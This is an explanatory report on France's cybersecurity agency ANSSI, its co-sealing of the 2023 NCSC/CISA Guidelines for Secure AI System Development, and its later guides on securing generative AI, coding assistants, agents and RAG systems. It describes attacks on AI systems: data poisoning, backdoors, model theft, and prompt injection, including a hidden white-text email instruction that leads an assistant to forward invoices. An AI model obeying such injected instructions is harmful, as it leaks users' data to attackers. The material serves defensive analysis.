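# France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

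## The November 2023 Guidelines and what co-sealing them meant

On 27 November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, twenty pages of advice for organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Twenty-one other public bodies put their names to it, including France's national cybersecurity agency, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI). The Guidelines are not binding. Whether adding ANSSI's name changed anything in France depends on what the agency agreed to that day and on what it and the French state did afterwards.

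France created ANSSI by decree in July 2009. The agency is a service of the Prime Minister, attached to the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN). In its report on 2023, ANSSI counted 634 civilian staff and a budget of €29.8 million before payroll. It described its job as protecting the country from cyberattacks, above all the administration and the operators of vital and essential services. It also helps to write French and European security rules. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary committee that ANSSI is neither an intelligence service nor an investigative one, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). By contrast, its co-signatories include the NCSC, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the American FBI and National Security Agency (NSA).

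### Why AI systems need security advice of their own

The agencies use "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. These systems run on ordinary computers, so ordinary attacks still work against them. But their behaviour also depends on the data they learned from and on what people type into them, and an attacker can manipulate both.

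The first kind of attack is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data or user feedback so that the model later misbehaves. For example, someone who can label thousands of malicious emails as harmless will train a spam filter to let them through. Reviewing the code won't reveal the attack because the attacker hasn't changed it.

Prompt injection works on a finished system, usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The attacker writes something that the model takes as an instruction, because the model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from the material it is supposed to process. In its press release on the Guidelines, the NSA (2023) listed worse performance, unauthorised actions and leaks of sensitive information as the possible results of these two attacks. An injected chatbot may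 only say something embarrassing, but if the model can send email or change files, the attacker can use it to do those things too.

An intruder can also steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Someone without access to the weights can send the model many queries and build an imitation from the answers, and similar methods can recover some of the training data. Opening a downloaded model file can let an attacker run programs on the machine, so NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* advise treating third-party model files as untrusted code.

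### Four stages, seventeen headings

The agencies arranged their advice by the life of a system, from the first design choices to the updates that follow its release.

| Stage | Headings |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise staff awareness of threats and risks; model the threats to the system; design for security as well as functionality and performance; weigh security benefits and trade-offs when selecting a model |
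| Secure development | Secure the supply chain; identify, track and protect assets; document data, models and prompts; manage technical debt |
| Secure deployment | Secure the infrastructure; protect the model continuously; develop incident management procedures; release AI responsibly; make it easy for users to do the right things |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor the system's behaviour; monitor its inputs; follow a secure by design approach to updates; collect and share lessons learned |

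Much of this would suit any software project, but some of the advice is specific to AI. For the design stage, the Guidelines say that if an AI component can trigger actions such as amending files, the provider should restrict what it can do, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. This is the document's most useful advice against prompt injection, because the surrounding software limits what the model can do even when an injection succeeds.

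During development, the provider should record where the training data came from, what the model is for, how it might fail, and which guardrails it has. Without this record, an organisation that discovers a poisoned dataset cannot tell which of its models were trained on it.

The Guidelines say that providers should supply good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers can reconstruct an attack. This is the deployment demand that would cost some companies money. Once the system is running, providers should treat a major update as a new version and test it accordingly, because a change to the data, the model or even the standing instructions can alter how the whole system behaves.

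The Guidelines address the provider as "you" and are written almost entirely in the present tense, as if the provider already followed every recommendation. For example, the provider releases a model only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, including red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The agencies let the provider decide how much testing is appropriate and what result would be bad enough to stop a release. They also say that not every guideline will apply directly to every organisation. Two companies with very different practices could therefore both claim, in good faith, to follow the Guidelines.

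### Who answers for the user's security

NCSC and CISA are firmer about responsibility. They hold that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, since those users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risk. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a small software firm, which built it on a model that a large AI company runs and rents out. The hospital cannot inspect the model, and the software firm, which is both a user of the model and a provider to the hospital, can hardly inspect it either. The agencies say providers should build in protections where they can and make the most secure setting the default. Where a risk remains, they should tell users down the chain what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

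The Guidelines primarily address providers who use a model hosted by an organisation or accessed through an external interface, and secondarily everyone else with a stake in the system.

The Guidelines define a "provider" in a note at the back as anyone, including a public authority, who builds or commissions an AI system and then brings it to market or into service under their own name or brand. The EU's AI Act, still under negotiation in November 2023, defines the term in almost the same words. Another note refers to a study of the Act by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, so the drafters certainly knew the European debate and probably borrowed the definition. Under the Act the definition determines who has legal obligations, while in the Guidelines it only identifies whom the advice is for.

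The Guidelines' idea that makers should answer for their customers' security comes from "secure by design", a campaign for software in general that CISA and its partners had set out earlier in 2023. Their paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, argued that manufacturers should build security in from the start and that their senior managers should treat it as a business priority. France did not co-write the first version, published in April. HSToday's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Guidance* lists three American agencies and the authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. CISA and 17 other organisations published an updated version in October, but CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* names only the FBI and the NSA among the 17, so it does not show whether ANSSI had joined by then.

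The Guidelines nonetheless credit the secure by design principles to CISA, the NCSC and "all our international partners". For the April paper, at least, that credits too many partners. By putting its name to the Guidelines, ANSSI also urged AI providers to follow principles whose first version it had not signed.

### What the agencies meant by co-sealing

None of the announcements defines "co-seal", and the agencies used the term loosely. The NCSC's press release for the launch, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, reports that agencies from 17 other countries "endorse and co-seal" the Guidelines, then calls them "signatories" a few paragraphs later. CISA described the text as "co-sealed" by 23 organisations. New Zealand's NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) uses "endorsed", while Japan's cybersecurity centre announced that it had signed, according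 to the Japanese software-law foundation SOFTIC. In a report on a crisis exercise, ANSSI (2025) used *cosignée* (co-signed) to describe a risk analysis that it had led and that 19 countries had joined.

All these words can describe an agency simply agreeing to have its name and emblem placed on a document that another agency led. From here on, "co-sealing" has that meaning.

The different figures given for how many bodies and countries took part are mostly consistent. The NCSC and CISA plus 21 partners make 23 bodies. They come from 18 countries, because the United States supplied three (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) and Estonia, Japan and Poland two each. The "17 other countries" are the same 18 without the United Kingdom. One error is in the NCSC's press release, which omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and so lists only 22 bodies. The NCSC also said in the release that every member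 of the G7 took part, which would have been untrue without a French body. The British therefore had a reason to want ANSSI's emblem whether or not they needed its help with the text.

The signatories of the Guidelines were agencies, ministries and a research institute, so no state became a party to an agreement and parliaments had nothing to ratify. Some of the press nevertheless treated the event as diplomatic. Redmondmag's *AI 'Secure by Default' Agreement Signed by 18 Countries* (2023) is typical. Officials had encouraged this reading. In the NCSC's release, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, spoke of a "historic agreement".

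The Guidelines differ even from a non-binding text between states. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which deals with the trade in commercial hacking tools, sets out practices for states, including those that support it, and its supporters write as "We as States and international organisations". A government that ignored the Code would at least be failing to follow practices it had endorsed for governments. The co-sealers of the Guidelines were advising others, chiefly companies, so ANSSI would not have broken its word if it had done nothing further about AI after November 2023.

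The companies did not promise to follow the Guidelines either. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* says technology firms and governments came together to "countersign" the text, but the Guidelines list OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the others only in the acknowledgements, as contributors. Several leading AI companies had made pledges about their own conduct in the voluntary commitments that the White House published in July 2023. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC's Claire W wrote that the Guidelines build on those commitments.

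Claire W's post makes one small commitment, which is that the NCSC and CISA will review the Guidelines regularly. They also invite feedback on how organisations have implemented them. The commitment does not include the other 21 bodies, one of which is ANSSI.

In a disclaimer near the front, the agencies state that they provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for loss, injury or damage from its use, except where the law requires it. They add that nothing in the document endorses any outside organisation or product, so a company cannot present its place in the acknowledgements as an endorsement. They also marked the text TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

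The Guidelines impose no legal duty and set no date by which providers should comply. Providers should share lessons and publish vulnerability notices with the wider security community, but no authority collects reports on whether they do. The agencies also named no body to check providers' work and set no penalty for ignoring the advice. A guidance document doesn't need these things, and CISA openly said it was offering "suggestions". Any force the Guidelines were to have in France therefore had to come from somewhere else.

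### How much of the text was France's

Little is publicly known about how an agency comes to co-seal a document. The launch announcements do not explain who saw a draft, when, or what happened to their comments. Scholars have barely begun to study the subject. In *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?*, Canbaz, Otal and colleagues (2025) mapped the agencies named on nine joint advisories that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025, and found 41 agencies with 442 links between them. American agencies were at the centre of the network, and the ten best-connected agencies included German and Dutch ones but no French one.

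The study cannot show who did the work, though. Its method links every agency on an advisory to every other, following the convention that co-authors have worked together, but whether they did is the point in doubt for a co-sealed document. Canbaz and colleagues call the dynamics behind such collaboration "poorly understood". The advisories they studied were also warnings about particular threats, which agencies may put together quite differently from general guidance.

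The evidence about France's role in the Guidelines is circumstantial, and most of it suggests a small role. None of the 17 organisations in the acknowledgements is French. The reading list includes three papers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), one from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and material from Australia and Singapore, but nothing from ANSSI. The panellists the NCSC announced for the launch event were from the British, American, Canadian and German agencies.

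Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Almost all the acknowledged contributors are American or British, and there is no German or Japanese organisation among them either, so the list reflects whom the two lead agencies consulted in industry and research. It doesn't show which partner agencies sent comments. The list also changed. Alexandra Brodie, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, counted 19 contributors, including Amazon.

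ANSSI had little to offer the reading list, since its 2023 bibliography contains guides on backups, remote working and Linux but none on securing AI systems. The panel is the weakest evidence of the three, because the NCSC wrote only that the panellists "include" those agencies, and appearing on a panel does not show who edited a draft. Comments from a partner agency would normally leave no public trace.

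The evidence that ANSSI contributed substantially is even weaker. The NCSC wrote that it and CISA had developed the text "in cooperation with" the 21 other bodies, and the NSA wrote that the two had "co-authored" it with the NSA and other partners. These phrases could mean anything from writing a chapter to approving a final draft. ActuIA, a French AI news site, credits ANSSI with a "crucial role" in establishing the Guidelines in an undated profile of the agency, but gives no source or details.

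ANSSI has not claimed as much for itself. It had good reason to mention a French contribution in *Building Trust in AI Through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* (2025), but the paper describes the Guidelines as the result of a collaboration with more than 20 international organisations, and its footnote lists CISA and the NCSC as the authors. ANSSI most likely read a draft, perhaps commented on it, and agreed to add its name, and no public evidence supports a larger role.

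ANSSI also seems to have done little to publicise the Guidelines in France, while other co-sealers were quick to promote them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) put the full text on its website the same day, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) announced that agency's endorsement. New Zealand's NCSC followed on 28 November with a statement from its deputy director-general, and the Japanese centre with a provisional translation.

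The only entry under partnerships in ANSSI's bibliography for 2023 is a joint report with the BSI on remote identity verification. The Guidelines and the secure by design paper are not listed there. ANSSI's report on the year, published in March 2024, does not mention the Guidelines either, though it does mention the board games the agency used to teach schoolchildren about cybersecurity. The English version, the *Annual Review*, published that June, also omits the Guidelines. ANSSI may well have announced its signature at the time, since an annual list could easily leave out a news item or a social media post.

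## ANSSI's own guides on securing AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Five months after co-sealing the Guidelines, ANSSI published its own guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, dated 29 April 2024. It contains 35 numbered recommendations for companies and public bodies that want to use generative AI. ANSSI released an English translation, *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, in September 2024.

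The 2024 guide is narrower than the Guidelines, which apply to every kind of machine learning, including models that spot fraudulent card payments for a bank. The guide deals mainly with LLMs that summarise documents, find information in them, answer questions as chatbots or write software. ANSSI leaves out ethics, privacy and intellectual property, which it considers outside its expertise.

ANSSI divides the life of an AI system into three phases. In training, developers teach the model using selected data. In deployment, they connect it to other software and test it, and in production people use it. ANSSI also sorts attacks into three families, borrowed from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Manipulation means misleading a working system with malicious requests, as in prompt injection. Infection means tampering with the system during training, through poisoned data or through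 a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. Exfiltration means stealing information from a working system, such as its training data, its users' requests or the model's weights.

The guide is especially useful on access rights. A company can control which employees open a file, but a model trained on that file can't apply the same permissions and may repeat passages to anyone who asks. A staff chatbot trained on salary records, for example, could reveal them to any employee who uses it. ANSSI therefore recommends training a model only on data that its users are entitled to see (R18). Documents that the system fetches when it handles a request can keep their permissions if the storage software supports them (R8).

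### One sentence about the Guidelines

ANSSI mentions the Guidelines once in the 2024 guide. After referring readers to other bodies for subjects the guide doesn't cover, ANSSI adds that it co-signed a paper on AI security by Britain's NCSC in November 2023. The bibliography credits the Guidelines to the NCSC and doesn't name CISA or ANSSI. But ANSSI described the joint analysis it led in February 2025, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques*, as building on the Guidelines.

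None of the 35 recommendations refers to the Guidelines, although ANSSI uses other British and American documents to explain them. On secure software development, it refers readers to a 2018 NCSC guide, a CISA paper and the Secure Software Development Framework of the American standards institute NIST. NCSC and CISA had aligned the Guidelines closely with that NCSC guide and the NIST framework. Where the Guidelines and the 2024 guide agree, it is most likely because both draw on the same established practice. ANSSI's staff may also have consulted the Guidelines while writing, but the agreement doesn't prove it.

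Like the Guidelines, the 2024 guide is voluntary. In the French text, ANSSI states that its recommendations are not binding unless regulation provides otherwise. The English translation omits this statement, but the French version prevails where the two conflict. ANSSI does point to some existing rules, such as the requirement that French government departments apply the state's cloud doctrine, *Cloud au centre*, when they choose where to host a model. That requirement comes from a government circular, so a company doesn't break a rule merely by ignoring the 2024 guide.

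### Where the advice matches and where it differs

Much of ANSSI's advice matches the Guidelines in substance but is more specific.

| Subject | The Guidelines | The 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and data sources | Assess and monitor the security of the supply chain | Map all software libraries, modules and external data sources, and assess how far to trust them (R3, R4) |
| Model files | Scan and isolate files from third parties | Use safer formats such as safetensors and forbid pickle, which can run code when opened (R6) |
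| Environments | Separate those that hold sensitive code or data | Separate training, deployment and production, for example with different networks, servers and accounts (R12) |
| Integrity | Record hashes or signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file | Check training data and model files for alterations (R19, R20) |
| Tests before release | Evaluate security, including by red teaming | Test the ordinary software for weaknesses and attack the model itself (R23) |
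| Logs | Record what goes into the system | Record requests, processing, calls to other software and replies (R29) |

The extra detail makes it easier to check whether a company follows the advice. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the company still loads pickle files, but would struggle to decide whether its precautions were "appropriate", a word that NCSC and CISA use often.

ANSSI is also stricter on two points. NCSC and CISA accept that a system may keep learning from its users if the provider checks the incoming data. ANSSI advises against retraining a model in production (R21) and wants organisations to avoid continuous learning as far as possible, partly because it gives attackers a way to poison the model. The Guidelines suggest making users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information to an outside AI service. ANSSI tells organisations never to put sensitive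 data into public tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or DeepL (R34).

R34 is hard to comply with as written. ANSSI counts personal details and a company's contractual, legal and financial data as sensitive, which covers much of what people handle in an office. Yet in R35 it tells organisations to regularly review third-party AI tools' access to their email and shared documents. An organisation that followed R34 strictly would have little reason to give a public tool access to either.

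Some of ANSSI's recommendations have no equivalent in the Guidelines. For example, ANSSI recommends a provider with SecNumCloud, its own security qualification, when an organisation uses a public cloud for a system that is critical, handles sensitive data or has users the organisation can't trust (R14). NCSC and CISA were writing for an international readership, so they could hardly have favoured a French qualification.

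ANSSI also wants organisations to reserve graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, for their AI systems (R16). Otherwise, sensitive data could leak to another application that shares the chip. Several models may share a processor if they have the same sensitivity and security needs. ANSSI also strongly recommends against using AI to write whole blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or the processing of sensitive data (R31).

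NCSC and CISA ask companies that supply AI to give customers good audit logs free of charge, deliver updates automatically and let outside researchers search for vulnerabilities. ANSSI recommends none of these measures. Under R29 an organisation should keep its own logs, but if a supplier runs the system and charges extra for logs, the customer has to pay or go without them.

The omissions make sense given ANSSI's audience. NCSC and CISA wrote primarily for providers, while ANSSI wrote mostly for organisations that install AI in their own networks, though its advice on training also applies to model builders. The hospital with the appointment assistant still can't inspect the model, but it can restrict what the assistant changes and keep another way to book appointments. These precautions can't replace the provider's. When an organisation doesn't trust the company that trained a model, ANSSI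 suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications, but few hospitals could do the audit.

### An email assistant under both sets of advice

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, searches shared documents, drafts replies and can send messages by itself. An attacker emails an employee and hides an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model also reads the hidden instruction and may follow it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never uses the assistant directly. ANSSI gives a received email as an example of the danger.

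Under R2, the company lists everything the assistant connects to, identifies the parts that handle its data, agrees with the supplier who is responsible for what, and considers what harm a malicious answer could cause. ANSSI recommends doing this before training, but a company that buys a finished model has to do it before connecting the model to anything. The analysis should show that anyone with the employee's email address can send text to a model that has permission to send mail. NCSC and CISA expect providers to do a similar exercise, which they call threat modelling.

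Under R26, the company documents, approves and encrypts each of the assistant's connections to other software, and checks that the assistant has permission to use it. These checks would keep the assistant out of the payroll system if nobody had approved that connection, but they wouldn't protect the invoices, because the assistant would be using approved connections.

R27 is the recommendation that would protect them. In it, ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automated actions when an AI system handles content that the organisation does not control. The assistant could still draft a message with the invoices attached, but an employee would have to send it. Under R9, an AI system must not automatically carry out critical actions, such as making bank transfers or creating privileged user accounts, wherever the instruction came from. Forwarding a few invoices might not count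 as critical, so R9 alone could leave the company exposed.

The Guidelines' equivalent advice is to restrict what an AI component can do. A provider could claim to follow it by limiting the assistant to 50 messages an hour, even though an attacker needs only one. ANSSI's wording leaves less room for such a weak restriction. But the Guidelines also advise providers to explain riskier capabilities and make users opt in to them. If the provider did this, automatic sending would stay off until someone turned it on, which would protect even companies that didn't know about R27.

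If the attack succeeds anyway, R29 helps the company find out how. ANSSI recommends recording the employee's request separately from the text sent to the model, because software often adds material to the request before the model receives it. In this case, the attacker's instruction would appear in the text sent to the model but not in the employee's request. The company would also have a record of the call to the mail software.

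Under R15, the company keeps a way of working without AI, so it can switch the assistant off while it investigates. The Guidelines also advise having alternatives ready for critical systems, but NCSC and CISA meant this for components that fail to meet security criteria, while ANSSI meant R15 for an AI system that breaks down or gives unreliable answers.

### Two papers with Germany's BSI

ANSSI's next advice on AI was *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), published jointly with BSI that October. It covers tools that suggest or write code for programmers. The earlier 2024 guide had covered these tools in three recommendations, including a ban on automatically running AI-generated code in the development environment (R30).

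The paper explains an attack that exploits AI assistants' mistakes. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code they download. An AI assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for the assistant to recommend it again.

ANSSI and BSI also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer because it sounds convincing. They cite studies in which developers considered AI-written code secure even though it regularly contained vulnerabilities. The same bias could weaken the protection in the email example, since an employee who approves a hundred drafts a day may stop reading them.

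The main recommendation for managers is that if programmers produce more code with AI, the teams that check it must grow to match. The agencies also want companies to forbid private accounts for business software and provide properly configured company accounts instead, after examining what the supplier may do with their data. This is more workable than R34 because it gives staff an approved tool. The agencies' view that assistants struggle with large, real-world codebases describes the tools of 2024 and quickly became outdated.

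ANSSI and BSI refer readers to the 2024 guide and a BSI study for the general risks of LLMs. In its announcement, ANSSI (2024) presented the paper as part of a series of projects by the two agencies but did not mention the Guidelines, which both had co-sealed less than a year earlier.

The second joint paper, ANSSI and BSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), applies to LLMs the principle that no user or component should be trusted just because it is already inside the network. The paper's web page shows 12 May 2026, but ANSSI's overview, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates it to 11 August 2025. The agencies recommend limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. The last recommendation is close to R9, although "supervision" could also mean watching a system act and stepping in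 when something goes wrong.

ANSSI's overview does not list the Guidelines among its publications on AI. The omission means little, because the overview also leaves out the coding paper, and the international section covers only work that ANSSI jointly led.

### Attacks, accidents and what ANSSI saw in 2025

In an undated note, *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, ANSSI defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of its vulnerabilities and of the measures that protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. ANSSI treats a chatbot's wrong answer as a security problem if someone caused it by poisoning the training data, but calls it a safety problem, which it leaves aside, if the chatbot made the answer up.

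The agency makes an exception for accidents that help attackers. One of its examples is a system that turns plain-language instructions into firewall rules. If the model mistakenly writes a rule that is too permissive, an intruder can later use it to get in.

ANSSI does not mention the Guidelines in the note, and its definition is narrower than their aims. NCSC and CISA want to help providers build systems that "function as intended", and a chatbot that invents answers does not function as intended, even when no attacker is involved. ANSSI does not keep strictly to its definition in practice. Its 2024 guide excludes model performance from its scope, but ANSSI still recommends testing the performance and quality of the model's answers before release (R24). It also justifies R9 partly by the tendency of LLMs to invent things.

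ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, a summary of the threat in 2025 published by its incident response team CERT-FR on 4 February 2026, provides some evidence about which precautions matter most. ANSSI knew of no incident in which an attacker had tampered with a generative model's training data, but leaks through ordinary use, which R34 addresses despite its practical difficulties, were well documented. Samsung employees had disclosed sensitive information about semiconductors through ChatGPT in 2023, and criminals had stolen and resold more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts between 2022 and 2023.

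The absence of known poisoning is weaker evidence, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone triggers it. ANSSI also cites research suggesting that 250 malicious documents can poison a model, regardless of how much other data it is trained on. By then, attackers were publishing malicious packages under names AI had invented, the method ANSSI and BSI had described in 2024.

ANSSI warned that the threat was changing quickly and needed to be reassessed regularly. The summary cites the NCSC's reports on how AI helps attackers, but refers readers to the 2024 guide for advice on securing AI systems.

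### Agents and retrieved documents

By 2026 organisations were connecting models to much more than email. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. To help organisations apply the 2024 guide, a working group at Campus Cyber, the French cybersecurity hub, wrote the *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), which does not cover agents.

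ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique* ("Securing an agentic AI system") on 30 October 2026. It is part of the agency's *Essentiels*, a series of short documents that give security professionals the key practices and refer them to fuller guides.

The 2024 recommendations are difficult to apply to agents. An agent can comply with R9 if it stops for approval before every critical action. R27 is harder to reconcile with agents because it would limit even the minor actions of those that read web pages and emails, as agents routinely do. ANSSI introduces the new guide by describing the series and its readers, without saying whether R9 applies to agents unchanged. Dropping R9 would be a surprising reversal, since the agency kept human supervision of critical decisions in its second paper with BSI.

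On 17 November 2026 ANSSI published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model, which can then use information that was not in its training data. The 2024 guide treats such documents mainly as a matter of access rights, though it includes a scenario in which an attacker controls an outside source. The new guide covers how a system accesses, selects and uses external sources. ANSSI says that attackers have already used some of the published attacks on the components of these systems. ANSSI does not mention the Guidelines when introducing either autumn guide.

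The email assistant shows why retrieved documents need separate advice. It also searches the company's shared files, so an attacker who can edit one of them can hide an instruction there instead of sending an email. The instruction can remain in the file for months until an employee's question leads the assistant to open it.

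## The 2025 joint analysis that ANSSI led

ANSSI published *Building Trust in AI through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach* on 7 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris. ANSSI led the document, and 19 foreign bodies co-signed the English version. The NCSC and CISA had led the 2023 Guidelines, which ANSSI co-signed.

In the French version, ANSSI describes the text as joint work with five French public bodies: the CNIL; the computing research institute Inria; the national testing laboratory LNE; the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD; and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to its press release on the summit, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), ANSSI also consulted companies and public organisations with experience of AI.

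The French version lists the foreign bodies only as co-signers, but the English disclaimer refers to "ANSSI and the authoring organisations". NCSC and CISA had used almost the same phrase in their 2023 disclaimer, and ANSSI probably adapted it, so the phrase is poor evidence that ANSSI wrote any of the Guidelines.

Both documents provide their information "as is", disclaim liability and endorse no outside product. In 2025 ANSSI and its co-signers added that their document was "only intended to contribute to discussions" on the risks and opportunities of AI. That description is oddly modest for a document with a long checklist of security measures, and it makes the text even less of a commitment than the Guidelines.

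### What the analysis takes from the Guidelines

The co-signers write that they want to help organisations assess threats and choose security measures, "building on the Guidelines for Secure AI Systems Development". They write "Systems" where the title has "System", but this is the clearest documented link between the Guidelines and ANSSI's later work. They do not say which parts they built on.

The analysis drew on the Guidelines, but ANSSI's own 2024 guide seems to have supplied more of the practical advice. In the checklist, the co-signers tell organisations to "identify, track and protect AI-related assets", which is nearly word for word one of the 17 headings in the Guidelines. Much of the rest is closer to ANSSI's guide, including the advice to use secure formats for model files, check how far to trust software libraries, and keep a way of working without AI.

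The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA follow a provider through the life of its product, while the 2025 analysis begins with an organisation considering whether to use AI at all. The French version of the analysis calls for a risk analysis before any deployment, but the English version says only that a deployment should "include" one.

The organisation first considers how sensitive the intended use is. The system's complexity, its security and how easily people can audit and explain it should all suit that use. A hospital might accept an opaque model for suggesting available appointments but not for deciding which patients can wait.

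The co-signers then divide the supply chain into computing power, models with their software libraries, and data. For the hospital's appointment assistant, one company might supply the first two and the hospital the data. The co-signers warn that security can vary considerably between suppliers, so a well-protected model may still depend on a badly protected dataset.

The organisation can then work through five risk scenarios. The hospital examples below are illustrations.

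| Scenario | What could happen at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Attack on the hosting or administration of the system | An intruder uses a stolen administrator password to take over the assistant |
| Supply chain attack | Someone tampers with an open-source library that the software firm used |
| Movement through connected systems | A patient's message hides an instruction, and the assistant sends out other patients' details |
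| Human and organisational failures | Staff stop checking the bookings, or paste medical records into an unapproved chatbot |
| Malfunction in the answers | Someone poisons the training data so that the assistant treats urgent cases as routine |

In its press release, ANSSI judged ordinary attacks, such as hijacking an account, more credible in the near future than attacks specific to AI. The co-signers likewise thought that poisoning took significant effort. Research that ANSSI cited a year later suggests that it takes less effort than they thought.

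### How much a system should do by itself

The joint analysis's main addition to the Guidelines is a way to decide how much autonomy an AI system should have. NCSC and CISA had asked providers to put "appropriate restrictions" on the actions an AI component could trigger. ANSSI and its co-signers say the system's autonomy should depend on the risk analysis, business needs and how critical the actions are, with a person approving those actions where necessary. The hospital could let its assistant book routine check-ups on its own, require a clerk's approval to move an operation, and keep it away from the emergency list.

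This is sensible, but it leaves companies wide discretion. "Business needs" are one of the criteria, and a company in a hurry can cite them to justify giving its AI system a lot of autonomy.

R9 of ANSSI's 2024 guide rules out automatic critical actions, whereas the 2025 checklist only tells organisations to "limit" them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security co-signed the 2025 document, but its summary, *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence*, uses "prohibiting" instead of "limit". It also lists a long-term loss of control over information systems as a risk in place of human and organisational failures. The Canadians may have summarised an earlier draft, in which case someone softened the advice before publication, or they may have paraphrased loosely.

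The joint analysis leaves out the Guidelines' firmest principle, that providers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Instead, its checklist has customers ask about their suppliers' reputation, finances and security standards, and whether they could get their data back if they changed supplier. A large bank can do this, but a small hospital will struggle to get useful answers from a company that runs one of the world's biggest models.

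Unlike the Guidelines, the analysis also contains advice for governments. The co-signers make five recommendations to policymakers:

- support research on attacks against AI, on protecting privacy and on the use of AI by attackers;
- develop the capacity to evaluate and certify the security of AI, using shared standards;
- promote good practice through clear guidance and existing regulation;
- bring cybersecurity agencies together with AI safety institutes, a group that would include France's evaluation institute INESIA, and define who is responsible for what;
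- continue international work after the summit.

None of these has a deadline or a budget, but they give the French government something to act on, which the Guidelines did not.

### Who signed in 2023 and in 2025

The 19 foreign co-signers came from 18 countries, because both the Dutch cybersecurity centre and the Dutch intelligence service, AIVD, signed. ANSSI later referred to 19 countries, which is correct only if France is included. Agencies from nine of those 18 countries had also signed the Guidelines.

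| Signed | Countries other than France |
|---|---|
| Both documents | Canada, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Only the 2023 Guidelines | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, United States |
| Only the 2025 analysis | Finland, Greece, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia |

Counting France, 13 of the 19 countries behind the 2025 analysis belonged to the EU, compared with six of the 18 behind the Guidelines.

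Most conspicuously, no US agency signed the 2025 analysis, although CISA had co-led the 2023 Guidelines and the NSA and FBI had joined them. Neither the analysis nor ANSSI's press release gives a reason.

The US refusal to sign the summit's political declaration does not by itself explain its absence from ANSSI's analysis, because Britain also refused and its NCSC still co-signed the analysis. Davies (2025), reporting for Euronews, wrote that Britain cited national security and that the US did not specify its reason, although Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris against too much regulation. Japan and Australia are also missing from the analysis.

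### An exercise with two attacks

On 11 February, the last day of the summit, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber, based on the joint analysis. ANSSI's report on the exercise, *AI & Cyber* (2025), counts 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies, along with 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI elsewhere gives the number of participants as 250, probably because it includes the facilitators and observers.

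In the tabletop exercise, participants discussed a crisis without touching real systems. ANSSI spread AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers across the rooms. Two facilitators ran each room, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario in stages and asked participants 11 questions along the way.

In the first part, which is more useful to most companies, opportunistic criminals exploited a flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an AI office assistant. In the second, a state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system. In its press release, ANSSI described a similar attack on a warehouse's cameras and called the method particularly complex to carry out.

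Participants also discussed how to repair a faulty model. A software maker can usually fix faulty code and release a new version, but retraining a model is expensive, and the new version may disrupt adjustments that customers have made to the old one. It can also be hard to identify which word or phrase triggers the bad behaviour. In ANSSI's annex on the discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, participants suggest tightening the filters around the model, replacing it temporarily, or adjusting some of its weights.

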